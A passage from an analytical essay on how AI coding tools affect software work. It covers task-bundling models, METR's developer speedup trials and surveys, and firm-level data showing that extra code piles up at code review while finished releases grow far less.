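Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by treating a job as a set of tasks that depend on one another. In an "O-ring" model, which the economist Michael Kremer introduced in 1993 and named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one task done badly lowers the value of the rest. This fits software well, since a well-designed payment page is worthless if it charges the wrong card.

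Suppose one person spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks: requirements, design, coding and review. Quality is proportional to the time spent, and ten hours gives a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, so it starts at 1. If AI takes over coding at the same quality, the person can spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three tasks, which raises the quality of each to 1.33 and output to about 2.4. Even if the AI's code were only half as good, output would still rise to about 1.2. Partial automation can raise a worker's pay through this effect, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

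If AI takes over a second task at a quality of 1, the person has 20 hours for each of the other two, and output rises to 4. If AI takes over a third, output stays at 4. If it took over the fourth, output would fall back to 1, because AI would be replacing a person who spends the whole week on that task and does it four times as well as before. On this account, the last human task is very hard to automate. Amodei seemed to have something like this in mind in May 2026 when he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent", as Gans reports in *The Last Ten Per Cent*.

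The weak point is the assumption that work keeps improving as people spend more time on it. A tech lead with 40 hours for a design will do better than with ten, but probably not four times better, and a requirements document may stop improving after the second day. Firms also have more reason to automate a worker's last task than the earlier ones. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a firm that could spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm still has to pay the worker if 19 other tasks remain, but saves the entire wage if it is the only task left. So a person's work could grow more valuable for years and then lose its value quickly. Even before then, higher output per person protects jobs only if customers want enough additional software to match it.

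The O-ring model also undermines the idea that automation moves up in neat stages. Automating one task changes the gain from automating the next, so a firm may do nothing for a while and then automate several tasks together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that the steps AI carries out tend to be next to each other in a workflow, and that AI is more likely to do a step if it already does a neighbouring one. AI is used less in jobs where the steps suited to it are scattered among other work. If this holds for software, AI will spread from coding to adjacent steps such as testing, debugging and opening the pull request. It might then reach design, which comes before coding, and review, which comes after, at about the same time.

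Learning by doing works against this spread. *Workflows and Automation* concludes that when some tasks make people better at others, automating the first few of those tasks may add little, because workers keep doing them to maintain their skills. A tech lead who stops writing code may get worse at reviewing it, so a firm has a reason to keep people writing some of the code until AI can review it too.

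### Coordination before hard engineering

Some management work looks easier for AI than difficult engineering, such as rewriting a payment system, which suggests that AI should take it over much sooner. Gathering status updates, scheduling, summarising meetings and writing weekly reports all consist of collecting and reworking text, and a small mistake rarely does much harm. In Imas's example of a project manager, the tasks AI can already take over include approving time sheets and handling logistics. This kind of work also takes considerable time. Microsoft's developers spent slightly more of their week on communication and meetings than on coding new features.

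Early evidence did not show automation moving from coding to management. People Second Thoughts interviewed in 2025 said AI had not substantially cut the time they spent on meetings or on developing specifications. Those interviews predate most coding agents, so the result may be out of date. But coordination may still take longer to automate than it seems it should, because a manager's clerical tasks are scattered between conversations, a pattern that Demirer, Horton and colleagues associate with less use of AI.

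The other reason is that coordination involves more than passing on information. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano argues that managers exist largely to decide who loses when departments want different things, and that people accept a decision they dislike if the process looks fair and someone answers for the result. On that view, many meetings exist to make decisions legitimate. AI could write up the meeting about refund rules, but someone would still have to tell the finance department that it isn't getting its way.

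Garicano's argument applies to conflicts, though, and many meetings involve none. It also concerns the manager's authority more than the manager's time, so a firm could keep one person with authority where it used to have five. Most likely, each role would split, with the clerical part of management automated early and people keeping the authority for longer. Coding and reporting would then be automated at about the same time, before the harder parts of both jobs.

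### Roles that merge

Roles could also blur before any of them disappears. A product manager with an agent can build a simple refund screen without waiting for an engineer. Second Thoughts' interviewees reported that the biggest gains were going to people like this, who weren't engineers but knew enough to judge the result. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) distinguishes "AI below", in which one expert directs many agents, from "AI above", in which AI supplies expertise to less-trained people who still make the decisions. A tech lead directing agents is an example of the first, and the product manager is an example of the second. Both would be doing jobs that used to take a team, without having moved up a rank.

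Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that whether merging prevails depends on how hard it is to separate a task from the rest of a job. Garicano gives three traits that hold tasks together, and software has all of them. Nobody can predict which tickets will be hard, doing one task makes people better at others, and when an agent drafts a change and an engineer approves it, it's hard to say who is responsible for a failure. These traits favour having one person handle a feature from request to release, with AI helping throughout.

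Gans thinks software companies may instead quickly separate oversight, client work and technical work, which would give them more specialists and fewer generalists. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), he shows that AI can lead firms to redraw jobs without automating anything, by reducing the context people lose when they hand work over. He also finds that a firm may keep its top job intact while the junior role that used to do the automated task disappears. The hierarchy would then shrink from the bottom without AI automating the lead's work, and data on job losses by level should eventually show whether that is happening.

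### Adoption at the pace of organisations

These arguments all assume that firms use AI for whatever it does well. The history of the telephone is a reason to doubt this. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) examines AT&T, once the largest company in the United States, where telephone operators at one time made up more than half the workforce. Inventors had built mechanical switches by the 1880s, but AT&T didn't begin replacing operators until the late 1910s, and automating this one function took nearly a century. Connecting calls was tied to almost every other part of the business, so the company couldn't change it without changing much else.

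If software firms behave similarly, the order will depend on which tasks a firm can change without reorganising. Coding would still be automated early, since agents already work through the same issues and pull requests as engineers. Planning would come late, because hiring, budgets and promotions depend on who does it. That is roughly the predicted order, but the pace would depend little on how capable the models are. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, hold a strong form of this view. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, they reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once its capabilities pass some threshold, even in software, where few regulations stand in the way.

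AT&T is an imperfect guide, because it had to install physical equipment. Ide and Talamàs note that a firm can run a better model on computers it already rents, so an improvement can reach every user at once. Telephone exchanges could not have been replaced as quickly as Google shifted to AI-generated code. But coding is also the step that fits most easily into existing organisations, so its fast adoption is weak evidence of how quickly the steps above it will be automated. New companies have no old structure to change, so a five-person start-up can give design, review and reporting to agents in the same week, while a bank with the same models may spend years deciding who is allowed to approve an agent's change.

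## How much faster do AI tools make individual developers?

The simplest way to test the predicted pace is to time developers doing similar work with and without AI. Researchers have run such trials since the early days of GitHub Copilot. In some trials, developers using AI finished tasks in less than half the time, and in others they took longer. A speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so 2x means half the time and anything below 1x means AI slowed the developer down.

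### Trials of autocomplete

Peng and colleagues ran the best-known early trial, published in 2023. They asked developers to write a basic HTTP server (a program that answers requests from web browsers) in JavaScript, and gave some of them Copilot. The group with Copilot took 55.8% less time, a speedup of about 2.3x. Later papers sometimes misstate this result. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes it as a 55.8% increase in productivity, which would be a speedup of only about 1.6x.

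Writing a small web server suits AI unusually well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that most software work is very different, that the developers could see the tests their code had to pass, and that the model had probably trained on many similar programs. Google's engineers gained less on a task closer to their normal work. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) lists a trial of 96 of its engineers in which three AI features, including code completion and a tool that turns plain-English instructions into code, cut the time spent on a complex task by 21%, a speedup of about 1.3x.

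Cui and colleagues ran field experiments on the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another very large company, and found that developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks. In another analysis, they found that access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft but only 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

Faster coding alone is unlikely to explain a 26% gain. Microsoft's developers spent 11% of their week coding new features. If Copilot had reduced that time to zero, and they had spent the free time on their usual mix of work, they would have finished about 12% more. The rest of the gain may come partly from help with debugging and tests, which the 11% leaves out, and partly from how researchers measure output. Becker and colleagues object that counts of pull requests, commits or lines of code can rise without anyone getting more done, because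 developers can split the same work into smaller pieces and AI can write longer code for the same function.

Cui and colleagues also found that less experienced developers gained more. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports little or no measurable speedup for senior developers who already knew their codebase, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports larger gains for developers newer to their company. These findings fit Ide and Talamàs's model of AI that can only assist people. However, one of the company studies summarised in *Usage, Effects and Requirements* found smaller gains among less experienced developers.

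### METR's trial in early 2025

Becker and colleagues work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Their own trial ran from February to June 2025 and timed 16 experienced developers on real tasks. The developers regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

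Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, none meant to take more than about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted the finished change for review as usual, made the corrections the reviewer wanted, and reported the total time. Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, AI could not appear to speed up the work just by splitting it into more tasks.

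The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, a speedup of 0.84x. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer, which barely excludes no effect. The raw gap was 34%, but random assignment had given the AI group slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and Becker and colleagues corrected for that.

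On average, the developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, compared with 38% for 54 machine learning experts and 39% for 34 economists. Even after the study, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20%. By that estimate, a task that takes an hour by hand would take 48 minutes with AI, but the measured average was about 71 minutes.

### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations, using interviews, surveys and screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and nothing conclusive on the other ten.

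Three of the likely causes of the slowdown involve the projects. The developers knew their code very well, which left AI little to add, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The codebases were big and about ten years old on average, and developers said AI did worse on such projects. Much of the important knowledge was also unwritten. For example, a maintainer may know that a strange-looking line is there because thousands of other programs depend on it, but the AI can't learn this from the code.

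The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Across 74 tasks with usable video recordings, developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and reading its output. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up that output and 4% waiting for the AI. On a larger scale, the same need to check AI output limits how many agents a tech lead can supervise.

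The fifth cause was over-optimism. The developers did not have to use the AI, and they presumably would have used it less if they had known it was slowing them down.

The evidence is weaker for several other explanations of the slowdown. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so they may have done more than the task required. But those who said their tasks had grown slowed down less than the rest. Some said they overused AI because they were in an experiment, but they slowed down about as much as everyone else. An unfamiliar editor doesn't seem to be the cause, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with it.

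With 16 developers, Becker and colleagues could not test these explanations separately, and they warn against relying on any one of them. They also don't claim that AI slows developers in general. Their result is compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in code the developer has never seen, and they expected more reliable models to do better even on the projects they studied. The tools they tested are now about a year and a half old, or several model generations.

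### Felt speed and measured speed

The slowdown may no longer hold, but the gap of about 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what happened still matters, because many claims about the pace of automation come from asking people how much faster they are. These developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they were otherwise reasonably good at estimating time. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

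Developers may have underestimated how long tasks took with AI because the work felt easier. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and the recordings show developers idle for more of the time when they could use it. Someone who spent part of an hour waiting for a model may well remember the task as easy and therefore short. Becker and colleagues list the possibility that developers gave up speed for ease among the explanations they couldn't confirm or rule out.

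*Evolving with AI* (2026) compares developers' survey answers with logs of their typing. In the survey, 82.3% said AI tools had made them more productive, and 56.5% said they spent less time coding. In the logs, AI users typed more characters over time, and their typing increased faster than that of non-users. More typing doesn't prove that they spent longer coding, but it fits poorly with the idea that AI was doing their typing for them.

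The 40-point gap between measured and self-reported speedup can't be used to correct the results of other surveys. As far as METR knows, its early-2025 trial is the only study that has both timed developers and asked the same developers how much faster they were, and its 16 developers worked on code that suited them far better than it suited the AI.

### The repeat trial, and who stayed away

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

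| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| From August 2025 | 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

The results suggest that the returning developers went from clearly slower with AI to probably faster in under a year, but neither of the later results rules out zero effect, and the ten who came back may not be typical of the original 16. METR calls the data very weak evidence about how much the speedup grew. It still thinks, mostly based on what developers told its researchers, that they were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before.

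METR also thinks the true gain is larger than the table shows, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain were missing from the trial. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and more and more developers refused to join on those terms. Those who refused were probably the ones who expected the most from AI.

The developers who did join chose which tasks to submit, knowing that they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held some tasks back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

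Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI. The other two take two hours each with AI and 20 hours each by hand. The whole list would take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a speedup of 2.8x. If she submits only the first eight, METR would measure no speedup. METR says that the missing people and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias, but in this example the missing fifth of the tasks accounts for the entire speedup.

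Some developers also abandoned tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people tend to abandon longer tasks, the average time without AI will be too short and the study will underestimate how much AI helps. Agents also made time harder to record, because a developer who starts an agent on one bug and works on another while it runs can't easily say how long the first took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by declining to take part.

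The refusals don't prove that AI makes people faster. The developers in the first trial believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and people can be reluctant to give up a tool because it makes work more pleasant. One of them, asked to come back, hesitated and explained, "I really like using AI!" Still, wrongly believing that a two-hour job would have taken 20 hours without AI would be a much larger error than misjudging an hour's work by a quarter.

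### Estimates without a comparison group

If the best users won't work without AI, researchers have to estimate how long their work would have taken without it. Amy Deng of METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. For each session, a language model read a shortened transcript, discarded the failed and abandoned parts, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the rest. Deng measured the time people spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message, counting each period once even if they were running several agents.

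Dividing the first number by the second gave factors from about 1.5x to about 13x, depending on the person. Deng treats these as a soft upper limit on each person's productivity gain, partly because the transcripts contain only the work people chose to give to an agent. She gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code at a 4x speedup and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day would have taken 16 hours of coding plus four of meetings, so the whole day's speedup is 20 divided by 8, or 2.5x.

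The estimates of time without AI probably ran high as well. Deng compared the model's estimates with 34 made by staff, and the model's were typically within a factor of two or three, but more often higher than lower. The model assumed a generic experienced engineer, while the staff mostly do work they specialise in and would finish faster. When several of them estimated their own speedup at the end of a day, all their estimates were below the calculated figure. If someone reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing, the count of time with AI includes almost none of it.

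The staff member with the highest factor averaged more than two main agents running at once, while nobody else averaged much more than 1.5. Deng thinks this may partly explain the high factor, and that METR's trials, in which developers took on one task at a time, could understate how much agents help people who run several in parallel. But the extra tasks people do in parallel sessions may also be less important.

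Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. Most of the others were researchers, academics, doctoral students, founders and managers. METR asked separately about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work they were producing). The median reported gain in speed was 3x. Three differently worded questions about value had medians from 1.4x to 2x. Respondents estimated that the gain in value had been 1.3x in March 2025 and expected it to be 2.5x by March 2027.

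METR's survey sample was not random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, and many were found through METR staff's own contacts. METR employees gave the lowest figures for value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they know about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed and adjust for it, though they may overcorrect.

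METR also examined the seven people who reported gains in value of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two others because what they said agents had done didn't match its sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity, not value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

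Surveys have tended to give higher figures than experiments, which may partly be because the surveys are more recent. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, before agents, while most of the surveys took place in 2025 or later. A Copilot trial from 2023 and a survey from 2026 can therefore give different figures and both be right.

### Why speed and value differ

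Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's total useful output. It differs from speedup because people change what they do when some tasks take less time, and METR (2026) works through the consequences in *Task Substitution and Uplift*. Suppose an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. If AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, the same work takes six hours, a speedup of 1.33x.

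But if she keeps splitting her time evenly, she now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. That would have taken 12 hours by hand, so the speedup on the new day's work is 1.5x. The uplift in value lies between the speedups on the old and new day's work. METR's example defines the value of a day as the square root of documents times pull requests, so that neither is worth much without the other. That value rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 1.41x.

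The three figures differ more when AI speeds up one task by a lot. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the speedup on the old work is 1.67x, the uplift is 2.24x and the speedup on the new work is 3x. This could explain why METR's respondents reported a 3x gain in speed but no more than 2x in value. When people estimate how much faster they are, they are probably thinking of the tasks they do now, some of which they would never have done by hand.

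METR calls a task that somebody does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". For example, an engineer at the online shop might have an agent build an animated map of refunds by city. The map would take 20 hours by hand and one with an agent, a 20x speedup, but if the finance department looks at it only twice, the shop is hardly better off. In Deng's check of the transcripts, one staff member would not have done the equivalent of three and a half of their eight pull requests without AI, and that optional work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

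The ordering, with uplift between the two speedups, assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. The developers in METR's first trial didn't know. Someone who shifts their work towards tasks where AI only seems to save time can end up less productive, and METR acknowledges that such mistakes could reverse the ordering.

### One task, two generations of model

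METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot that avoids some of the problems that spoiled the repeat trial. METR chose the task, so participants couldn't hold back the ones that AI does best, and nobody had to work without AI. METR randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) run as fast as possible.

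People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup from changing the model alone. People were using Opus 4.6 as recently as this spring, so this is the most direct evidence that newer models are still making people much faster.

The 1.8x can't be multiplied by an earlier figure to get the total effect of AI, because no trial has compared Opus 4.6 with working by hand. The task also suits an agent, which can repeatedly measure and improve a script's running time in a way that isn't possible for most of what a software engineer produces. On tasks like this the easy improvements come early, so a modestly better result can take many more hours to reach.

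### What researchers count

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it. A typical study used about five. Even for task completion time, the most basic measure, some researchers timed people while others asked them to rate their speed on a scale, and the tasks ranged from exercises to real work. Wittig and colleagues concluded that studies can usually be compared only on whether AI helped, not on how much.

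Wittig and colleagues sorted 167 results from the studies that set out to measure productivity. About 63% were positive, 10% negative and 23% neutral, with a few mixed. Results were less often positive when the method was more rigorous. Where researchers only described a tendency, 81% of results were positive, compared with 54% where they ran a statistical test. Results based on developers' own perceptions were positive 71% of the time, compared with 55% for objective measures. Wittig and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because several results often come from the same study.

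Survey wording accounts for part of this. A developer who disagrees that an AI tool has improved their productivity may mean that it made no difference or that it made them less productive, so a slowdown like the one METR measured would not show up in the answers.

The review also complicates the early finding that AI helps beginners most. Five studies suggest this for junior developers, but results for senior developers varied. Some studies reported smaller gains, no significant effect, or a decline, and one found gains only for experienced developers. Harder tasks were associated with smaller gains, and practice with the tools mostly with larger ones, but most studies hardly discussed such factors. Of the 44 factors that Wittig and colleagues collected, 21 came from the METR trial of early 2025.

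Some of the most consistently positive results in the review were for task completion time. The main exceptions were in how long pull requests waited for review or merging. One study found that reviews took longer once developers had AI, one found that they took less time, and one found no significant difference. Only six of the 45 studies followed developers over a long period, so there is little evidence on whether the time saved in writing code is later lost to maintaining it.

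## Do faster developers mean more finished software?

Companies buy AI coding tools to finish more software, but a trial that times one developer on one task doesn't measure whether the company as a whole does. Code still has to get through review, testing and release, and the people who do that work may be no faster than before. *Pass-through* is the share of a gain in coding that shows up as more finished software. If engineers write 40% more code and the company ships 10% more features, pass-through is a quarter.

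### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. The same arithmetic applies to a software project. If coding takes up a share *p* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Here 1 − *p* is the time everything else still takes, and *p*/*s* is the coding time that remains. Bain estimates coding's share at 25% to 35%, so 0.3 is a reasonable value for *p*. Suppose the shop's split-payment feature takes 100 days, 30 of them coding.

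| Coding becomes | Days of coding | Days in total | Speedup of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 15 | 85 | 1.18x |
| 10 times faster | 3 | 73 | 1.37x |
| instant | 0 | 70 | 1.43x |

Half of the possible saving comes from the first doubling in speed, so after that even much better coding tools change little.

The law assumes that the other 70 days stay the same and that the team builds the same things as before. But AI may shorten the other steps too. Halving those 70 days without speeding up coding gives a speedup of 1.54x, more than instant coding would, and halving them while coding gets ten times faster gives 2.6x. Teams can also gain more than the law predicts by doing more of the work that AI has made faster, as the engineer in METR's example did.

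Faster coding can also lengthen the other steps. If ten of the 70 days are code review, and reviewing agents' code takes 50% longer, the feature takes 78 days instead of 73 and the speedup drops to 1.28x.

The law adds up the days on one project, but most companies have many projects competing for the same few people. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* applies the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt's Theory of Constraints, which holds that speeding up one step gains nothing if the next step already has a queue. Code review is often that next step, because useful output can't exceed what people have time to review, as in Demirer and colleagues' formula for partial automation.

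### Hundreds of firms, before and after adoption

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), by two Harvard economists, is the largest attempt to measure pass-through inside companies. It uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks engineering teams' activity. The paper first appeared in January 2026, and its August version covers 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include code saved on GitHub, tickets in the issue tracker Jira, calendar meetings, and use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

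Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted the tools at different times. If one firm starts using agents in March and a similar one in September, the second firm's record from March to August suggests what would have happened at the first without agents. Subtracting the second firm's change from the first's removes the effect of anything that influenced both, such as a slow summer across the industry.

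They released a revised version on 14 November, with data up to August 2026 from 655 firms and 445 million events. The November figures here come from software writer Chris Woodruff's account of that version, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

| Change after adoption | Assistants (August version) | Agents (August version) | Agents (November version) |
|---|---|---|---|
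| Lines of code | +12%, not significant | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | small rise, not significant | small rise, not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |

Firms resolve a Jira issue once the work is running on live servers, so resolved issues are much closer to finished software than pull requests. Chen and Stratton also counted resolved "epics" (whole projects or features) and again found only small, insignificant rises. Among the coding measures, the only significant effect of assistants was a 9% rise in commits.

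Dividing the increase in resolved issues by the increase in code gives a rough measure of how much of the extra code leads to finished work. In the August version, the increase in resolved issues was at most 40% of the increase in lines of code. In the November version, it was about 31% of the increase in lines, or 38% of the increase in pull requests. The November estimate for resolved issues is slightly above the August version's upper bound. The most likely reason is the five additional months of data, when firms had better agents and more practice with them, but the set of firms also changed. Finished work seems to have started rising, though more slowly than code.

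Engineers with agents don't seem to be taking on bigger issues. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer to resolve, and the average prediction didn't change after adoption. Jellyfish offered other explanations when it announced the preliminary results. Engineers may be spending the time they save on extra testing and cleaning up old code, which customers rarely notice, and cautious companies may be using AI on their bug backlogs instead of important features.

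There is also no clear evidence that firms used the gains to cut staff. Using LinkedIn profiles, Chen and Stratton rule out agents reducing total employment by more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers alone is also close to zero, but it is much less precise and compatible with a fall of up to 13.8%.

### Why code piles up at review

After firms adopted agents, code review slowed down. According to Woodruff, the November version reports that the time from opening a pull request to approval rose 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and reviews, once started, took 58.5% longer and drew 38.6% more comments per change. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August version, reports that reviewers requested nearly twice as many corrections per pull request, although the pull requests were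 no bigger. This suggests that agents' drafts were worse as well as more numerous.

In Chen and Stratton's model, AI raises the amount of code that engineers submit and changes its quality, and both affect how much reviewing the code needs. Suppose the shop's engineers open 20 pull requests a week. Each takes an hour to review, and half go back for corrections and need a second hour, so reviewing takes 30 hours a week. With agents, the engineers open 27, and 80% of them need the second hour, so reviewing them all would take about 49 hours. If the reviewers still have only 30 hours, they approve about 17 pull requests a week, down from 20 before the shop had agents. To approve 23, the team needs about 41 hours for reviewing, and the extra hours would most obviously come from the time that engineers no longer spend coding.

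Firms seem to have shifted labour from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. This is some of the best evidence that engineers are taking on part of a tech lead's job, because it comes from records of work at hundreds of firms. They found no move away from coding tasks with assistants such as Copilot.

The model also shows why hiring more reviewers may not help much. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so a firm's review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of its system. Chen and Stratton interviewed a junior engineer who said "code review was still the bottleneck", as quoted by Pipeline Mag. Only one senior engineer on that project could approve changes, and got to the junior's work about once a week. By the November version, 79.1% of the firms had adopted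 AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

Pipeline Mag concludes that adding reviewers, human or AI, addresses the volume of code when the real problem may be the quality of drafts. In the example above, if engineers corrected their agents' drafts before submitting them and reviewers again sent back only half, the 27 pull requests would take about 41 hours to review instead of 49.

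Slower review may also be protecting customers. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Woodruff had written that most teams were approving AI code without reading it, but he withdrew the claim after seeing their results. He points out, though, that the paper has no data on outages, which bug report counts can easily miss.

### What else changed when firms adopted agents

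Comparing firms that adopted at different times controls for industry-wide trends, but not for other changes a firm made around the time it adopted. Some firms seem to have tightened their approval rules after outages. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said AI-written changes had caused outages at their company, which now requires a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code. If many firms added such rules soon after adopting agents, part of the increase in review time comes from the rules and would shrink if firms relaxed them.

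Chen and Stratton defend their comparison by noting that firms take different amounts of time over security checks, legal approval and pilots, for reasons plausibly unrelated to how fast they are growing. But executives who rush a tool through approval may be pushing for speed in other ways too, which would make agents look better than they are. A firm that is falling behind might also hurry, which would make agents look worse than they are.

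The study counts a firm as an adopter even if some of its engineers never open the tool. If half the engineers used agents and each of them wrote 60% more code, the firm's total would rise by only 30%. Light use lowers the estimated gains in both code and finished issues, so it distorts pass-through less than either gain. All the firms also pay for software that monitors their engineering, and Woodruff suspects that they are more disciplined than most. The count of resolved issues gives fixing a misspelt label the same weight as building a new checkout system. The check on predicted length adjusts for an issue's size, but not for whether anyone wanted the feature.

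### Where reviewers let more through

Some teams have avoided the queue by reviewing less. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He, Agarwal and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

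The company came close to its goal in April 2026, the tenth month. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target. It rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI, then kept growing as they used it more. After accounting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5x to AI. Splitting work into smaller pieces can't explain the gain, because pull requests got larger and included proportionally more features and bug fixes. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of it. Senior and junior engineers gained about equally, while managers gained the most relative to their previous output. This pattern fits roles blurring better than everyone moving up a level.

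Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not undo merged changes more often, and fixes after merging stayed flat. These measures miss any fault that takes more than a few months to surface. The study by He and colleagues stopped at merged code, so it can't show how many more features the company finished.

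Open-source projects also seem to review agents' work more lightly than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) compared pull requests on public GitHub projects and found that agents' changes merged faster than people's in every month it covered. A smaller share of agents' changes got any review, though that share was growing. Agents may not have caused the lighter review, however. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) tracked 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in projects without agents. The changes that Awan could link to agents were improvements, with developers testing somewhat more and writing descriptions of their code changes that were 76.8% longer.

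The companies in Jellyfish's data have customers and, in some cases, rules requiring senior approval, so they have reason to delay merging code. Volunteers on an open-source project can merge a change and undo it the next day. A rise in merged pull requests can therefore come from faster work or lighter checking, and the count alone doesn't distinguish them.

### More code, slightly more releases

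MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reported in September 2026 that developers with AI tools raised their coding activity by up to 180% but released only 30% more software. It describes the study by Demirer and colleagues that also supplied the definitions of partial and full automation. The study combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal data on who used which tool, from 2022 to 2026.

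Many developers who appear not to use AI do use it privately, so Demirer and colleagues didn't compare users with non-users at the same moment. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. For a developer who had adopted all three generations of tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone), they estimate these increases:

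| Measure | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

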